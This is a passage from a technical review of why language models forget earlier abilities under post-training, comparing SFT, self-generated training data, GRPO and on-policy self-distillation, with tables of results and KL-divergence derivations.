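Chen and colleagues then changed how often the model wrote its answers. In *Iterative-SFT*, the current model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the problems, and training again uses only the correct ones. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models this way with IFEval and MMLU until each had learned the task about as well as with ordinary SFT. Compared with GRPO, Iterative-SFT caused mild extra forgetting or none, while Self-SFT and ordinary SFT caused severe forgetting. Because Iterative-SFT could run for more passes than the other two, its advantage can't come from less training.

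The comparison doesn't separate two effects of training on new answers, though. Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT use the same kind of data in the first pass. From the second pass on, Self-SFT repeats answers that the model has already seen, while Iterative-SFT supplies new ones. The new answers match the current model better, but they also give it less chance to memorize particular wordings. Separating these effects would require a run that draws new answers from the starting model for every pass, which Chen and colleagues don't report. They also didn't try Iterative-SFT on Llama, which forgot more than Qwen in most of their SFT runs.

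They got a similar result by saving the answers a model wrote during a GRPO run and using them for SFT on the starting model. The resulting model learned slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more. The SFT model didn't write these answers itself, so training answers don't have to match the current model exactly. It may be enough that they come from models only slightly ahead of the learner in training.

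At the far end of the scale, the model writes new answers for every update. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 does this while still only imitating correct answers. Chen and colleagues ran it on their two larger models:

| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 |
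| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 |

The models learned less from REINFORCE than from SFT in five of the six rows, which could explain part of REINFORCE's smaller drops. But in the last row, Qwen gained slightly more on Countdown from REINFORCE than from SFT, and the REINFORCE model forgot nothing on average while the SFT model lost 29 points. On this task at least, a model avoided forgetting by imitating its own fresh answers, with no penalty for wrong ones.

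### Why saved answers sometimes do little harm

The Alpaca experiments seem to contradict Chen and colleagues' results for Self-SFT. Students trained on their own saved chat replies lost little, even when the students had written those replies under an instruction to talk like a pirate and were then trained without it. The main exception was IFEval, where pirate talk itself can break the rules of a task.

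The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, and no one has varied them one at a time. What follows is therefore inference.

**Filtering.** Self-SFT keeps only correct answers, and the chat experiments kept ordinary replies. If a model imitates an unfiltered sample of its own answers, the first updates cancel out on average, as the identity for equal weights showed. With filtering, they no longer cancel, so training moves the model in a particular direction. Filtering also changes the mix of problems in the training data, because easy problems contribute up to five answers and those the model never solves contribute none.

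A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT test. But their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still forgot a lot when trained at an even lower rate, so a high rate can't fully explain the forgetting.

Self-SFT trains on one kind of problem thousands of times. On MMLU, up to five answers to each of 12,000 questions could give 60,000 examples per pass, all ending in the same set phrase. Alpaca's examples are more varied, which makes it harder for a model to learn one format for everything.

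**Size of the change.** Self-SFT has to make the model better at something, while a model that copies its own ordinary chat has nothing new to learn. However, training a model to talk like a pirate changed its behavior a lot and did little damage to its mathematics. Changing the vocabulary may be harmless as long as the reasoning steps stay the same.

Chen and colleagues' average includes two safety test sets, but the chat experiments didn't test safety. Some of the apparent conflict could come from safety losses that the chat experiments couldn't detect.

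Self-SFT doesn't always cause severe forgetting, even when the answers are filtered and the task is narrow. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, using saved answers that the model had written with the help of hints and keeping only the successful ones. Its score on the problems rose from 27.9% to 42.7%, while its average on four other tests fell only from 43.5 to 41.4. GRPO left that average only slightly higher, at 41.8. Self-SFT may have caused larger drops in Chen and colleagues' experiments because their models were older and less robust, or because the training settings differed.

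A model can still forget when trained on its own unfiltered answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* trained Qwen3-32B on its own outputs, and the model's IFEval score fell. According to the lab, random noise moves the model slightly in the first updates, and the saved answers then become more and more outdated.

### A prompted copy as the teacher

Iterative-SFT and REINFORCE can only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces some of the time, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. *On-policy self-distillation* is meant to add outside information while still training on the model's own text. It uses two copies of the same model. The student receives only the question, and the teacher also receives a hint, such as an expert's answer.

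In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' version, the teacher's prompt contains the question and a demonstration, followed by a request to "answer with a response of your own". Training then takes these steps:

1. The student writes an answer to the question without seeing the demonstration.
2. The teacher reads the student's answer token by token. At each point it gives its own probabilities for the next token, with the demonstration in view.
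3. An update moves the student's probabilities at each point towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's, and the process repeats with a new question.

Suppose that partway through a calculation the student gives the token "plus" a probability of 0.5 and "times" 0.2. The teacher, which has seen the expert multiply, gives them 0.1 and 0.6. One version of the loss is KL(student‖teacher), which weights each token by log(teacher's probability / student's probability). "Plus" gets log(0.1/0.5) = −1.6 and "times" gets log(0.6/0.2) = 1.1, so the loss makes "plus" less likely and "times" more likely. GRPO would instead compute one weight from the final result and apply it to every token in the answer.

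Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues got their best results with the opposite order, KL(teacher‖student). The SFT loss corresponds to this order, so their method can still be a form of imitation, with the teacher's next-token probabilities replacing a single correct token. The main difference from SFT is that the student learns to match the teacher on text the student generated.

They tested the teacher on tool use, where a model has to choose the right command for a request. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems on its own and 100% with the demonstration in its prompt. The demonstration contains the right command, so the perfect score means little by itself, but the reasoning was also valid in the 50 answers they read by hand. The teacher also stayed closer to the starting model than a model trained with SFT on the same demonstrations. KL(teacher‖start) was 0.68, and KL(trained‖start) was 1.26.

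They then compared the two methods on three tasks, choosing the settings for each by its accuracy on the new task. The drop is an average over six benchmarks of general ability:

| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | Self-distillation gain | Self-distillation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.1 | 12.1 | 38.1 | 1.0 |
| Tool use | 20.3 | 9.5 | 27.7 | 0.1 |
| Medical questions | 5.4 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

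Self-distillation learned more and forgot less than SFT on every task. The chemistry demonstrations came from GPT-4o, so another model's answers did far less harm when used as hints than when used as text to copy. The average doesn't show that the model's IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 66.8 after self-distillation on chemistry, though it fell to 35.3 with SFT. SFT on medical answers without reasoning steps had made Olmo worse, but self-distillation on them raised its accuracy to 43.7%, and its replies kept most of their length.

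Self-distillation kept its advantage over SFT when one model learned three skills in a row. With SFT, performance on each skill fell once training on the next began, but with self-distillation the model largely kept the earlier skills. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues did not compare self-distillation with GRPO, so these results don't show that it causes as little forgetting as reinforcement learning.

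To test whether the good teacher alone explained the advantage of self-distillation, other students imitated a saved set of the teacher's answers. On tool use, these students did better than those trained with ordinary SFT but worse than those trained with self-distillation. This comparison measured how well the students learned, not what they forgot. Another experiment tested forgetting more directly, using a separate model as the teacher. The teacher had learned a programming task by SFT and had forgotten a great deal. A student that learned from this teacher on text the student generated itself picked up the task but largely kept its general programming ability. This suggests that the text a model trains on matters more than how much its teacher has forgotten.

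Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT, because the student has to generate an answer for every example. Its benefit also depends on how well the model can use a hint. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned less than with SFT, while the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models gained four and seven points more than with SFT. Self-distillation also worked poorly for turning a model that doesn't reason step by step into one that does, because the teacher tends to answer the same way as the student.

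### When self-distillation forgets more than GRPO

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, reached a much less favorable result. They studied SDPO, the method that Hübotter and colleagues had introduced. It also uses a prompted copy as the teacher, but in these experiments the hint was a correct solution that the model itself had produced earlier, not an expert's. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. After each stage, they tested it on ten benchmarks covering these subjects, logic and general knowledge. The table gives the average score:

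| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, teacher's weights fixed | SDPO, teacher moves 5% towards the student at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Programming | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

With a fixed teacher, SDPO learned more than GRPO at first and kept up with it for two stages. After the mathematics stage, SDPO scored 56.4% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the model's starting score, while GRPO's had risen to 57.3%. Tool use fell most, from 48.5% to 37.4% during the stage meant to teach it, and then to 9.9% after the programming stage.

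With the moving teacher, the model broke down completely and endlessly repeated the command that puts a final answer in a box. The instructions to use this command were in the mathematics and science prompts but not in the tool-use prompts. Wang and colleagues explain the breakdown as a feedback loop. The student produces the command too often, the teacher takes on some of the student's weights and gives the command a higher probability, and the next update makes the student produce it even more often. Training on tool use before science avoided the total collapse, but the model still lost most of its tool-use ability. When the updates ignored a random 75% of the tokens, the average after the third stage was 23.5, still far below the starting model's.

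Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues saw a mild form of the same problem. Some of their students began replies with phrases like "Based on the text", although only the teacher had seen a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss removed these phrases. In both cases the student copied features of the teacher's answer that had no bearing on whether it was correct. A reward for the final result is the same for all correct answers, but a teacher that has been shown a particular solution also favors that solution's wording and format.

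Two features of Wang and colleagues' comparison favor GRPO. First, SDPO's learning rate was 0.00001, ten times GRPO's. GRPO made four updates on each batch of answers and SDPO made one, which only partly offsets this difference. Second, SDPO learned more in the first two stages, so the two methods hadn't gained equally when the later tasks began. These differences might explain some of the forgetting, but they hardly explain why a model would get worse at tool use while being trained on it.

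The size of the failure also depended on the model. Olmo-3-7B-Think ended the same sequence at 45.6 with a fixed teacher, about where it had started (46.0), though GRPO took it to 59.9. On another Qwen model, after three tasks, GRPO reached 71.8, SDPO fell to 11.6 and SFT to zero. Self-distillation may thus still be an improvement on SFT, even where it does much worse than GRPO. (A score of zero on every test suggests that the SFT model could no longer produce a usable answer, so it says little about how much knowledge was left.)

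The evidence is more favorable after training on a single task. In Hübotter and colleagues' own test on programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, while their averages on the four other tests were 42.4 and 41.8. The 0.6-point advantage is too small to show that SDPO forgets less, but it clearly didn't forget more. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the averages also matched after training on mathematics alone, but some scores had already fallen. Accuracy dropped from 62.9% to 58.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from 81.6% to 74.5% on logic puzzles, while GRPO barely changed either. *sd problems* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found larger losses from self-distillation, of up to 40% on mathematics benchmarks.

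The type of hint is a more likely reason for the failures than the long sequence of tasks or the training settings. The sequence doesn't fully explain them, since Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' model learned three tasks in a row without trouble, two of them drawn from the same sources of science and tool-use problems that Wang and colleagues used. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' settings weren't clearly gentler, because the ranges they searched included both SDPO's learning rate and the 5% teacher update. An expert's demonstration stays the same however the student changes, so it keeps pulling the teacher back towards good answers. When the hint is the model's own earlier solution, any bad habit in the student can enter the teacher through the prompt as well as the weights. This is only an inference, and the two groups also used different models. Running both kinds of hint on one model,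 through the same sequence of tasks, would test it.

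## Why training on a model's own answers moves it less

A model that imitates its own newly generated answers keeps far more of its other abilities than one that imitates another model's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Training on its own correct answers moves a model toward the nearest distribution that is always correct.

### The nearest always-correct distribution

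Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, with probabilities 0.50, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.02, and only the second and fourth are correct. Correct answers have a total probability of 0.42, so if we sample many answers and discard the wrong ones, the second makes up about 95% of what is left (0.40/0.42) and the fourth about 5%. Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma implies that this is the closest distribution to the starting model, measured by KL(trained‖start), among those that give only correct answers.

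The proof is short. Let p be the model's distribution, S the set of correct answers, p(S) their total probability, and f the filtered distribution, so that f(y) = p(y)/p(S) for every correct answer. Any always-correct distribution q puts all its probability on S, where p(y) = p(S)·f(y). Therefore

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / (p(S)·f(y)) ) = KL(q‖f) + log( 1/p(S) ).

The last term is the same for every q, and KL(q‖f) is zero only when q equals f. The filtered distribution is therefore the closest, at a distance of log(1/p(S)).

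The table compares four targets for the example. The distances use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat.

| Target | Second answer | Fourth answer | KL(target‖start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own filtered answers | 0.95 | 0.05 | ln(1/0.42) = 0.87 |
| A teacher who always gives the second answer | 1 | 0 | ln(1/0.40) = 0.92 |
| A teacher who gives each half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.72 |
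| A teacher who always gives the fourth answer | 0 | 1 | ln(1/0.02) = 3.91 |

All four targets are 100% accurate, but the last is more than four times as far away as the first. Ordinary SFT data can easily resemble the last row. For their mathematics task, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers per question from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and kept one correct answer. This procedure does not favor answers that the starting model was likely to give.

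The lemma measures distance as KL(trained‖start), but Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(start‖trained) predicts forgetting best. KL(start‖trained) is infinite for any always-correct target, because the target gives no probability to wrong answers that the starting model sometimes gave. A formula in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes most of this mismatch by splitting either KL into three parts: the change in accuracy, the changes among correct answers and the changes among wrong ones. At any given accuracy below 100%, both KLs are therefore smallest when answers keep their old proportions within the correct group and within the wrong group.

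### From filtering to reinforcement learning

With rewards of 1 and 0, the average policy-gradient update is

E[ R(y) · ∇ log p(y) ] = p(S) · E[ ∇ log p(y) ],

where y comes from the model on the left and from the model's filtered answers on the right. Each RL update is thus an SFT update towards the filtered version of the current model, scaled by its accuracy. After the update, the model has changed slightly, and the next round filters the new distribution.

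Shenfeld and colleagues' convergence theorem covers the whole training process. It assumes a reward of 1 or 0 and a convex family of distributions that the model can represent. Under some further conditions, policy gradient converges to the distribution with the smallest KL(trained‖start) among those in the family that are always correct, even without an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

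The detailed proof also makes demanding assumptions. It requires an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the model's parameters apart from a normalizing term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form one. The proof also assumes that every member of the family gives every answer nonzero probability, and that at least one member is always correct. These two assumptions conflict if wrong answers exist, so the always-correct distribution has to be a limit that training approaches without reaching.

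Finally, the proof requires the model to fit the filtered distribution exactly in each round, or with errors that add up to a finite total. Real training takes one small step instead. In the four-answer example, suppose that each answer has its own adjustable score and a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The policy gradient raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so at first the second answer's score rises 20 times as fast as the fourth's. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the fourth answer has a probability of about 0.2%, compared with 5% in the filtered distribution. With further training, the model approaches always giving the second answer, so it ends up with less variety than the nearest solution but only slightly farther away, at 0.92 nats instead of 0.87.

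The theorem makes it plausible that RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model, but it doesn't prove this for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments provide more direct support. On the chemistry questions, both GRPO and REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 matched SFT's accuracy while moving the model much less from its starting point.

They also tested whether SFT could match RL if it had the ideal target. Given an image of a handwritten digit, a small network had to name any even digit if the image showed an even one, or any odd digit if it showed an odd one. They first trained the network on this task and on recognizing clothes, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognized clothes. In one SFT version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. In another, they drew the labels from the nearest always-correct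 distribution, which they could calculate for each image. The fixed labels caused more forgetting than RL, and the calculated labels caused less. An imitation loss can therefore preserve old abilities well, at least in a small network, if the training answers have the right distribution.

### Why saved answers still cause forgetting

Self-SFT trains on the starting model's own correct answers, so by the lemma its target is the ideal one. Yet in Chen and colleagues' experiments it caused severe forgetting, while GRPO caused almost none.

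Their measurements suggest that Self-SFT doesn't reach the ideal target. Across the six combinations of model and task for which they report distances, KL(start‖trained) was 7 to 26 times as large after Self-SFT as after GRPO. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MMLU, it was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO. Raising accuracy on a question from 50% to 99% contributes only 1.6 nats, so higher accuracy can't account for a distance of 39.3. Most of the distance must come from changes in the relative probabilities of the correct answers, or of the wrong ones, which the ideal target would leave unchanged.

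The lemma concerns the full filtered distribution, but Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per problem, which is too few to represent it. In the four-answer example, five samples would miss the fourth answer 90% of the time and include no correct answer 7% of the time. The problem is worse with real answers, because a model can word an answer in so many ways that it rarely repeats itself. If the starting model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, a model that always produced that exact wording would be 22 nats from the starting model.

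Training repeatedly on the same saved answers encourages the model to memorize their wording. RL also works from small samples, but Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs used each group of answers for one update and then discarded it. Chance preferences in one group can therefore cancel out against those in later groups.

This explanation fits the digit experiment, where the calculated labels worked well. The network had only ten possible labels, so even a modest number of samples represented the target well. The explanation also fits the milder forgetting after Iterative-SFT, although the answers there were more recent too. Chen and colleagues do not report testing Self-SFT with more samples per problem.

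**Unsolved problems.** The lemma applies to each question separately, and filtering leaves no training examples for a question the model never answers correctly. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured how much this affects learning. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training, on 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty. For Self-SFT, he sampled 192 answers to each problem and kept the correct ones. The GRPO runs used the same problems and the same total of 19,200 samples.

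Of the 100 problems, 34 were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 answers that Self-SFT kept came from them. Five problems had no answers kept. On new problems, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 69.6% with Self-SFT and to 78.8% with GRPO. About 85% of GRPO's improvement came from hard problems, which GRPO continued to sample as often as easy ones.

Chaudhry then kept only the 73 problems that the starting model had solved sometimes but not always in eight attempts. This didn't help Self-SFT, which reached 66.9%, against 77.8% for GRPO. Sampling new answers in three rounds raised accuracy to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. Some of that improvement may have come from the extra training steps and examples. The rest of the gap could come from several differences, including GRPO's use of wrong answers, its higher learning rate and its 300 rounds of sampling.

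These results concern accuracy on one artificial task. They show that saved answers can be a poor substitute for RL as a way to learn, but Chaudhry didn't measure forgetting. Too many easy problems could plausibly cause some forgetting, because training on any particular sample of answers pushes the model towards the wordings in that sample, even when filtering removes nothing.

Chaudhry also found that, given 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 98% of 100 test problems and the GRPO models solved about 96%. GRPO had made correct answers more likely without making new problems solvable, which fits the theory that RL works by repeatedly filtering what a model already produces.

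**Shared parameters.** The lemma assumes that training can adjust the answers to each question independently. But all the answers depend on the same weights, so even a perfect fit on the training task could change answers elsewhere. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the distributional theories, which don't explain how learning correct answers produces errors on old tasks. It proves for a simple linear model that copying a teacher's preferences among equally correct wordings can produce such errors. In Self-SFT the wordings are the model's own, so this mechanism would need another source of new preferences, such as a small sample that overrepresents some wordings. No one has tested whether Self-SFT causes forgetting this way in a language model.

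### When a model has room for a new behavior

Chen and colleagues explain RL's advantage differently, starting from a common intuition about KL divergence that predicts the opposite result. SFT minimizes KL(target‖trained), which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to answers that are common in the target. SFT is therefore *mode-covering*, meaning that it tends to spread the model over every cluster, or mode, of answers in the target. RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(trained‖target), which grows much less when the model misses a cluster. RL is therefore *mode-seeking*, so the model might be expected to settle on the new task and abandon its old behavior.

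To see when this happens, they simulated the old behavior and the new task as two bell curves on a line, which together form the target distribution. The old curve is centered at −3 and has 75% of the probability, and the new one is centered at 3.5 and has 25%. SFT trains the model on points drawn from the new curve, while RL trains it on points drawn from the model itself. They measured the gain as the increase in the model's overlap with the new curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the drop as the decrease in its overlap with the old one.

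When the model is a single bell curve near the old behavior, it can learn the new task only by moving or stretching the curve. To gain 0.9 on the new task, SFT loses 0.64 on the old one and RL loses 0.70. The intuition that SFT forgets less is correct in this case, because SFT stretches the curve and leaves more of it over the old behavior.

The order reverses when the model has two curves, and RL then causes less forgetting than SFT. One curve starts near the old behavior and the other at 0.5, between the old and the new. RL moves the second curve to the new task and leaves the first largely unchanged. SFT stretches the second curve and then moves probability away from the first, which causes a drop of 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble this case because they already have many kinds of behavior. For example, a model learning number puzzles can build on its existing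 arithmetic without losing its ability to hold a conversation.

The simulation's results depend on its settings. In the two-curve comparison, SFT's learning rate was 15 times RL's, because SFT failed to learn the new task at RL's rate. RL also began to forget when the second curve started further from the new task, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' view that RL forgets more on unfamiliar tasks.

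### What the two-cluster theorems prove

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) formalized this picture as theorems in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. Suppose the model already represents both the old and the new cluster perfectly, and training can change only *w*, the share of probability on the old cluster. The desired value of *w* is *a*.

They prove that SFT on new data alone drives w to zero. If the clusters don't overlap, the KL divergence that SFT minimizes is simply

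KL(new data‖model) = log( 1/(1 − w) ).

This is 1.39 when w is 0.75, 0.29 when w is 0.25, and zero only when w is zero. The model forgets the old behavior even though it represents that behavior perfectly, because any probability on the old cluster is unavailable for the new data. The result holds whatever the clusters' shape, even when they overlap.

For RL, they minimize KL(model‖target), where the target contains both clusters in the desired proportions. The best value of w is then a, so the old behavior keeps its share. They also prove that training barely moves the center of an old cluster that is already in the right place. If the clusters are bell curves of the same shape, the gradient on that center contains a factor of at most about exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance between the clusters in standard deviations. This bound is about 0.14 at d = 4 and 0.0003 at d = 8.

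These results describe averages over unlimited samples. If only 1% of the model's answers fall in the old cluster, a batch of 64 will contain none of them about half the time, and the update will be the same as if the old behavior didn't exist. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan propose adding some old examples to each batch and reweighting them so that the average update stays the same.

A more serious objection to reading the theorems as a comparison of SFT with RL is that the two methods have different targets. The SFT target contains only the new cluster, while the RL target already includes the old one. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show in their own analysis that if a fraction of the SFT data comes from the old cluster, SFT makes w equal to that fraction. When the targets are the same, both methods therefore have the same best solution, and the direction of the KL divergence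 does not affect which behaviors survive.

The RL target contains the desired share of old behavior because they chose a reward that produces it. An ordinary reward need not. Suppose that the starting model has 75% of its probability on the old cluster, and that new answers earn a reward of 1 and old ones 0. With a penalty strength β, the RL target's share of old answers is

0.75 / ( 0.75 + 0.25 · exp(1/β) ).

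With the penalty strength β at 0.5, the old cluster's share falls to 29%. At 0.05, the value in Chen and colleagues' main GRPO runs, it falls below one in a hundred million. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove a similar result for TTT-Discover, another method that trains for reward, which updates a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem. They show that the best share for the old cluster is zero unless the penalty is strong enough.

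Their analysis of self-distillation models the teacher as a blend of the student and an expert's demonstration. If the demonstration has any constant influence on the teacher and training starts close enough to it, teacher and student both converge to the demonstration's mix of old and new behavior. This isn't guaranteed when the teacher depends only on the student. The result supports the earlier suggestion that SDPO broke down because its hints came from the model itself, although the theorem also assumes that the demonstration preserves some old behavior.

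The theorems can't explain why GRPO caused so little forgetting without any penalty in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. In the two-cluster model, old and new answers compete for the same probability, so rewarding one takes probability from the other. A language model receives number puzzles and requests for conversation as different prompts, so a reward for solving puzzles doesn't directly favor worse conversation. Whether conversation suffers depends on how training on one kind of prompt changes the model's answers to another through their shared weights, which the two-cluster model leaves out.

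## Whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model forgets, without first having to explain how training on one task disturbs another. An obvious choice would be how far the model's answers have moved on its old tasks, but a language model can do so many things that nobody could list them all. They propose measuring the movement on the new task instead. Under their proposed law, forgetting depends on

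the average of KL(start‖trained) over prompts from the new task,

whatever algorithm did the training. A developer could estimate this during training without keeping any old data. The law would also explain RL's advantage. RL would forget less only because it moves the model less, and SFT that moved the model equally little would forget equally little.

### ParityMNIST

Testing the law takes hundreds of training runs, which would take too much compute with large language models. So Shenfeld and colleagues did most of their testing on the small digit-naming network, whose odd-or-even task they call ParityMNIST (MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits). For a picture of a 6, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so a network can be 100% accurate with many different output distributions.

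The network has three layers, and it uses the same ten outputs to recognize ten kinds of clothing from a second collection, FashionMNIST. An extra input marks which task an image belongs to. They first trained the network on 500 images from each collection, giving each digit a random label of the right parity. The second stage, on digits alone, took five forms:

- GRPO
- GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting network
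- SFT with the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one
- SFT with 0 or 4 at random for even digits, and 1 or 5 for odd ones
- SFT with labels drawn from the ideal target, the always-correct distribution nearest to the starting network

They varied the learning rate and the length of training and saved snapshots along the way, which gave them about 500 networks per method.

The loss of clothing recognition followed a single curve when plotted against KL(start‖trained), whichever method had trained the network. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two fixed labelings led to different trade-offs between digit and clothing accuracy, but the same curve fitted both.

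They compared KL(start‖trained) with other possible predictors:

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start‖trained) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained‖start) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by each weight's importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest effect in any one direction (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between the output distributions | 0.56 |
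| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Training time alone can't explain why KL predicts forgetting well. Anything that grows during training will correlate with forgetting to some extent, especially when the data includes checkpoints from partway through training. But the distance the weights move also grows during training, and it predicted forgetting much less well.

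A quadratic curve fitted to the language model results had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Noise must contribute, because KL between language models has to be estimated from a sample of answers. But R² would also be lower if something other than KL also affected forgetting.

The paper's strongest evidence comes from SFT on the ideal target. If KL determines forgetting, SFT should forget least with these labels, and it did forget less than RL. Another network, trained by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network, matched that network's accuracy on both digits and clothes, which also fits the law.

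However, the ideal target may have been unusually easy to learn. The starting network had trained on random labels of the right parity, so it probably spread its answers fairly evenly over the five correct labels. The ideal target would then be almost the same as what the network had already learned, while the fixed labelings made it stop using three or four of those labels. The result may not apply to a language model learning something it can't yet do, because it has no target that close to what it has already learned.

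### The two orders of KL

The law uses KL(start‖trained), but the theorem that RL converges to the nearest solution uses KL(trained‖start). The two behave very differently as a model approaches perfect accuracy. Take a model that starts with 42% of its answers correct, and suppose that training raises its accuracy without changing the proportions among the correct answers or among the wrong ones:

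| Accuracy after training | KL(start‖trained) | KL(trained‖start) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 1.99 | 0.81 |
| 99.9% | 3.33 | 0.86 |
| 99.99% | 4.66 | 0.87 |

As the trained model's error rate falls, KL(trained‖start) levels off at 0.87, but KL(start‖trained) rises by about 1.3 with each tenfold drop and has no upper limit. This is because the starting model gave 58% of its probability to answers that the trained model almost never gives. If forgetting kept rising with KL(start‖trained), a model would forget much more as its error rate fell from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, although its behavior would hardly have changed.

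The theorem doesn't explain the law, because the nearest solution in one order is infinitely far away in the other. The mismatch matters less in practice because trained models keep some probability on wrong answers. In ParityMNIST, the two orders predicted forgetting almost equally well.

The same problem affects the definition of the ideal target. Shenfeld and colleagues define it as the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL(start‖target), which is infinite for every candidate. But the infinite part comes from the wrong answers and is the same for all candidates. The rest of the sum is smallest when the correct answers keep their old proportions, which also minimizes KL(target‖start). If they calculated the labels this way, as seems likely, the flaw doesn't affect the experiment.

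### Tests on other tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the law on their two smaller language models. They estimated KL(start‖trained) from 100 examples for each combination of model, task and training method. Across all 18 combinations, the correlation between KL and the drop was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only about 27% of the variation. Models trained with GRPO had both a low KL for their task and a small drop, as the law predicts. The law does worse at distinguishing SFT on another model's answers from Self-SFT:

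| Model | Trained on | Self-SFT: KL | Self-SFT: drop | SFT: KL | SFT: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 |

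In four of the six rows, the method with the larger KL had the smaller drop. Some of the KL differences are small enough to be noise, since 100 examples give only a rough estimate. But on Countdown, the Qwen model lost ten points more from SFT than from Self-SFT, even though SFT had a slightly lower KL.

KL predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. GRPO on Countdown gave the Llama model a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting on average, while SFT on IFEval gave it a KL of 61.1 and a drop of 26 points. Values this large suggest that Chen and colleagues summed the KL over all the tokens in an answer, which would give tasks with longer answers a higher KL. Pooling the three tasks may therefore make the law look worse than it is, and no single KL value can serve as a safe limit for every task.

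Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law on models that were learning new facts from documents. One set, KUP, contains 5,000 invented news stories that contradict what the models know, and the other, BioASQ, contains 3,226 biomedical texts. For each model and set of documents, they compared six training runs, correlating the average KL per token on the training documents with the loss on IFEval and on mathematics:

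| Model | Documents | Correlation with loss on IFEval | Correlation with loss on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

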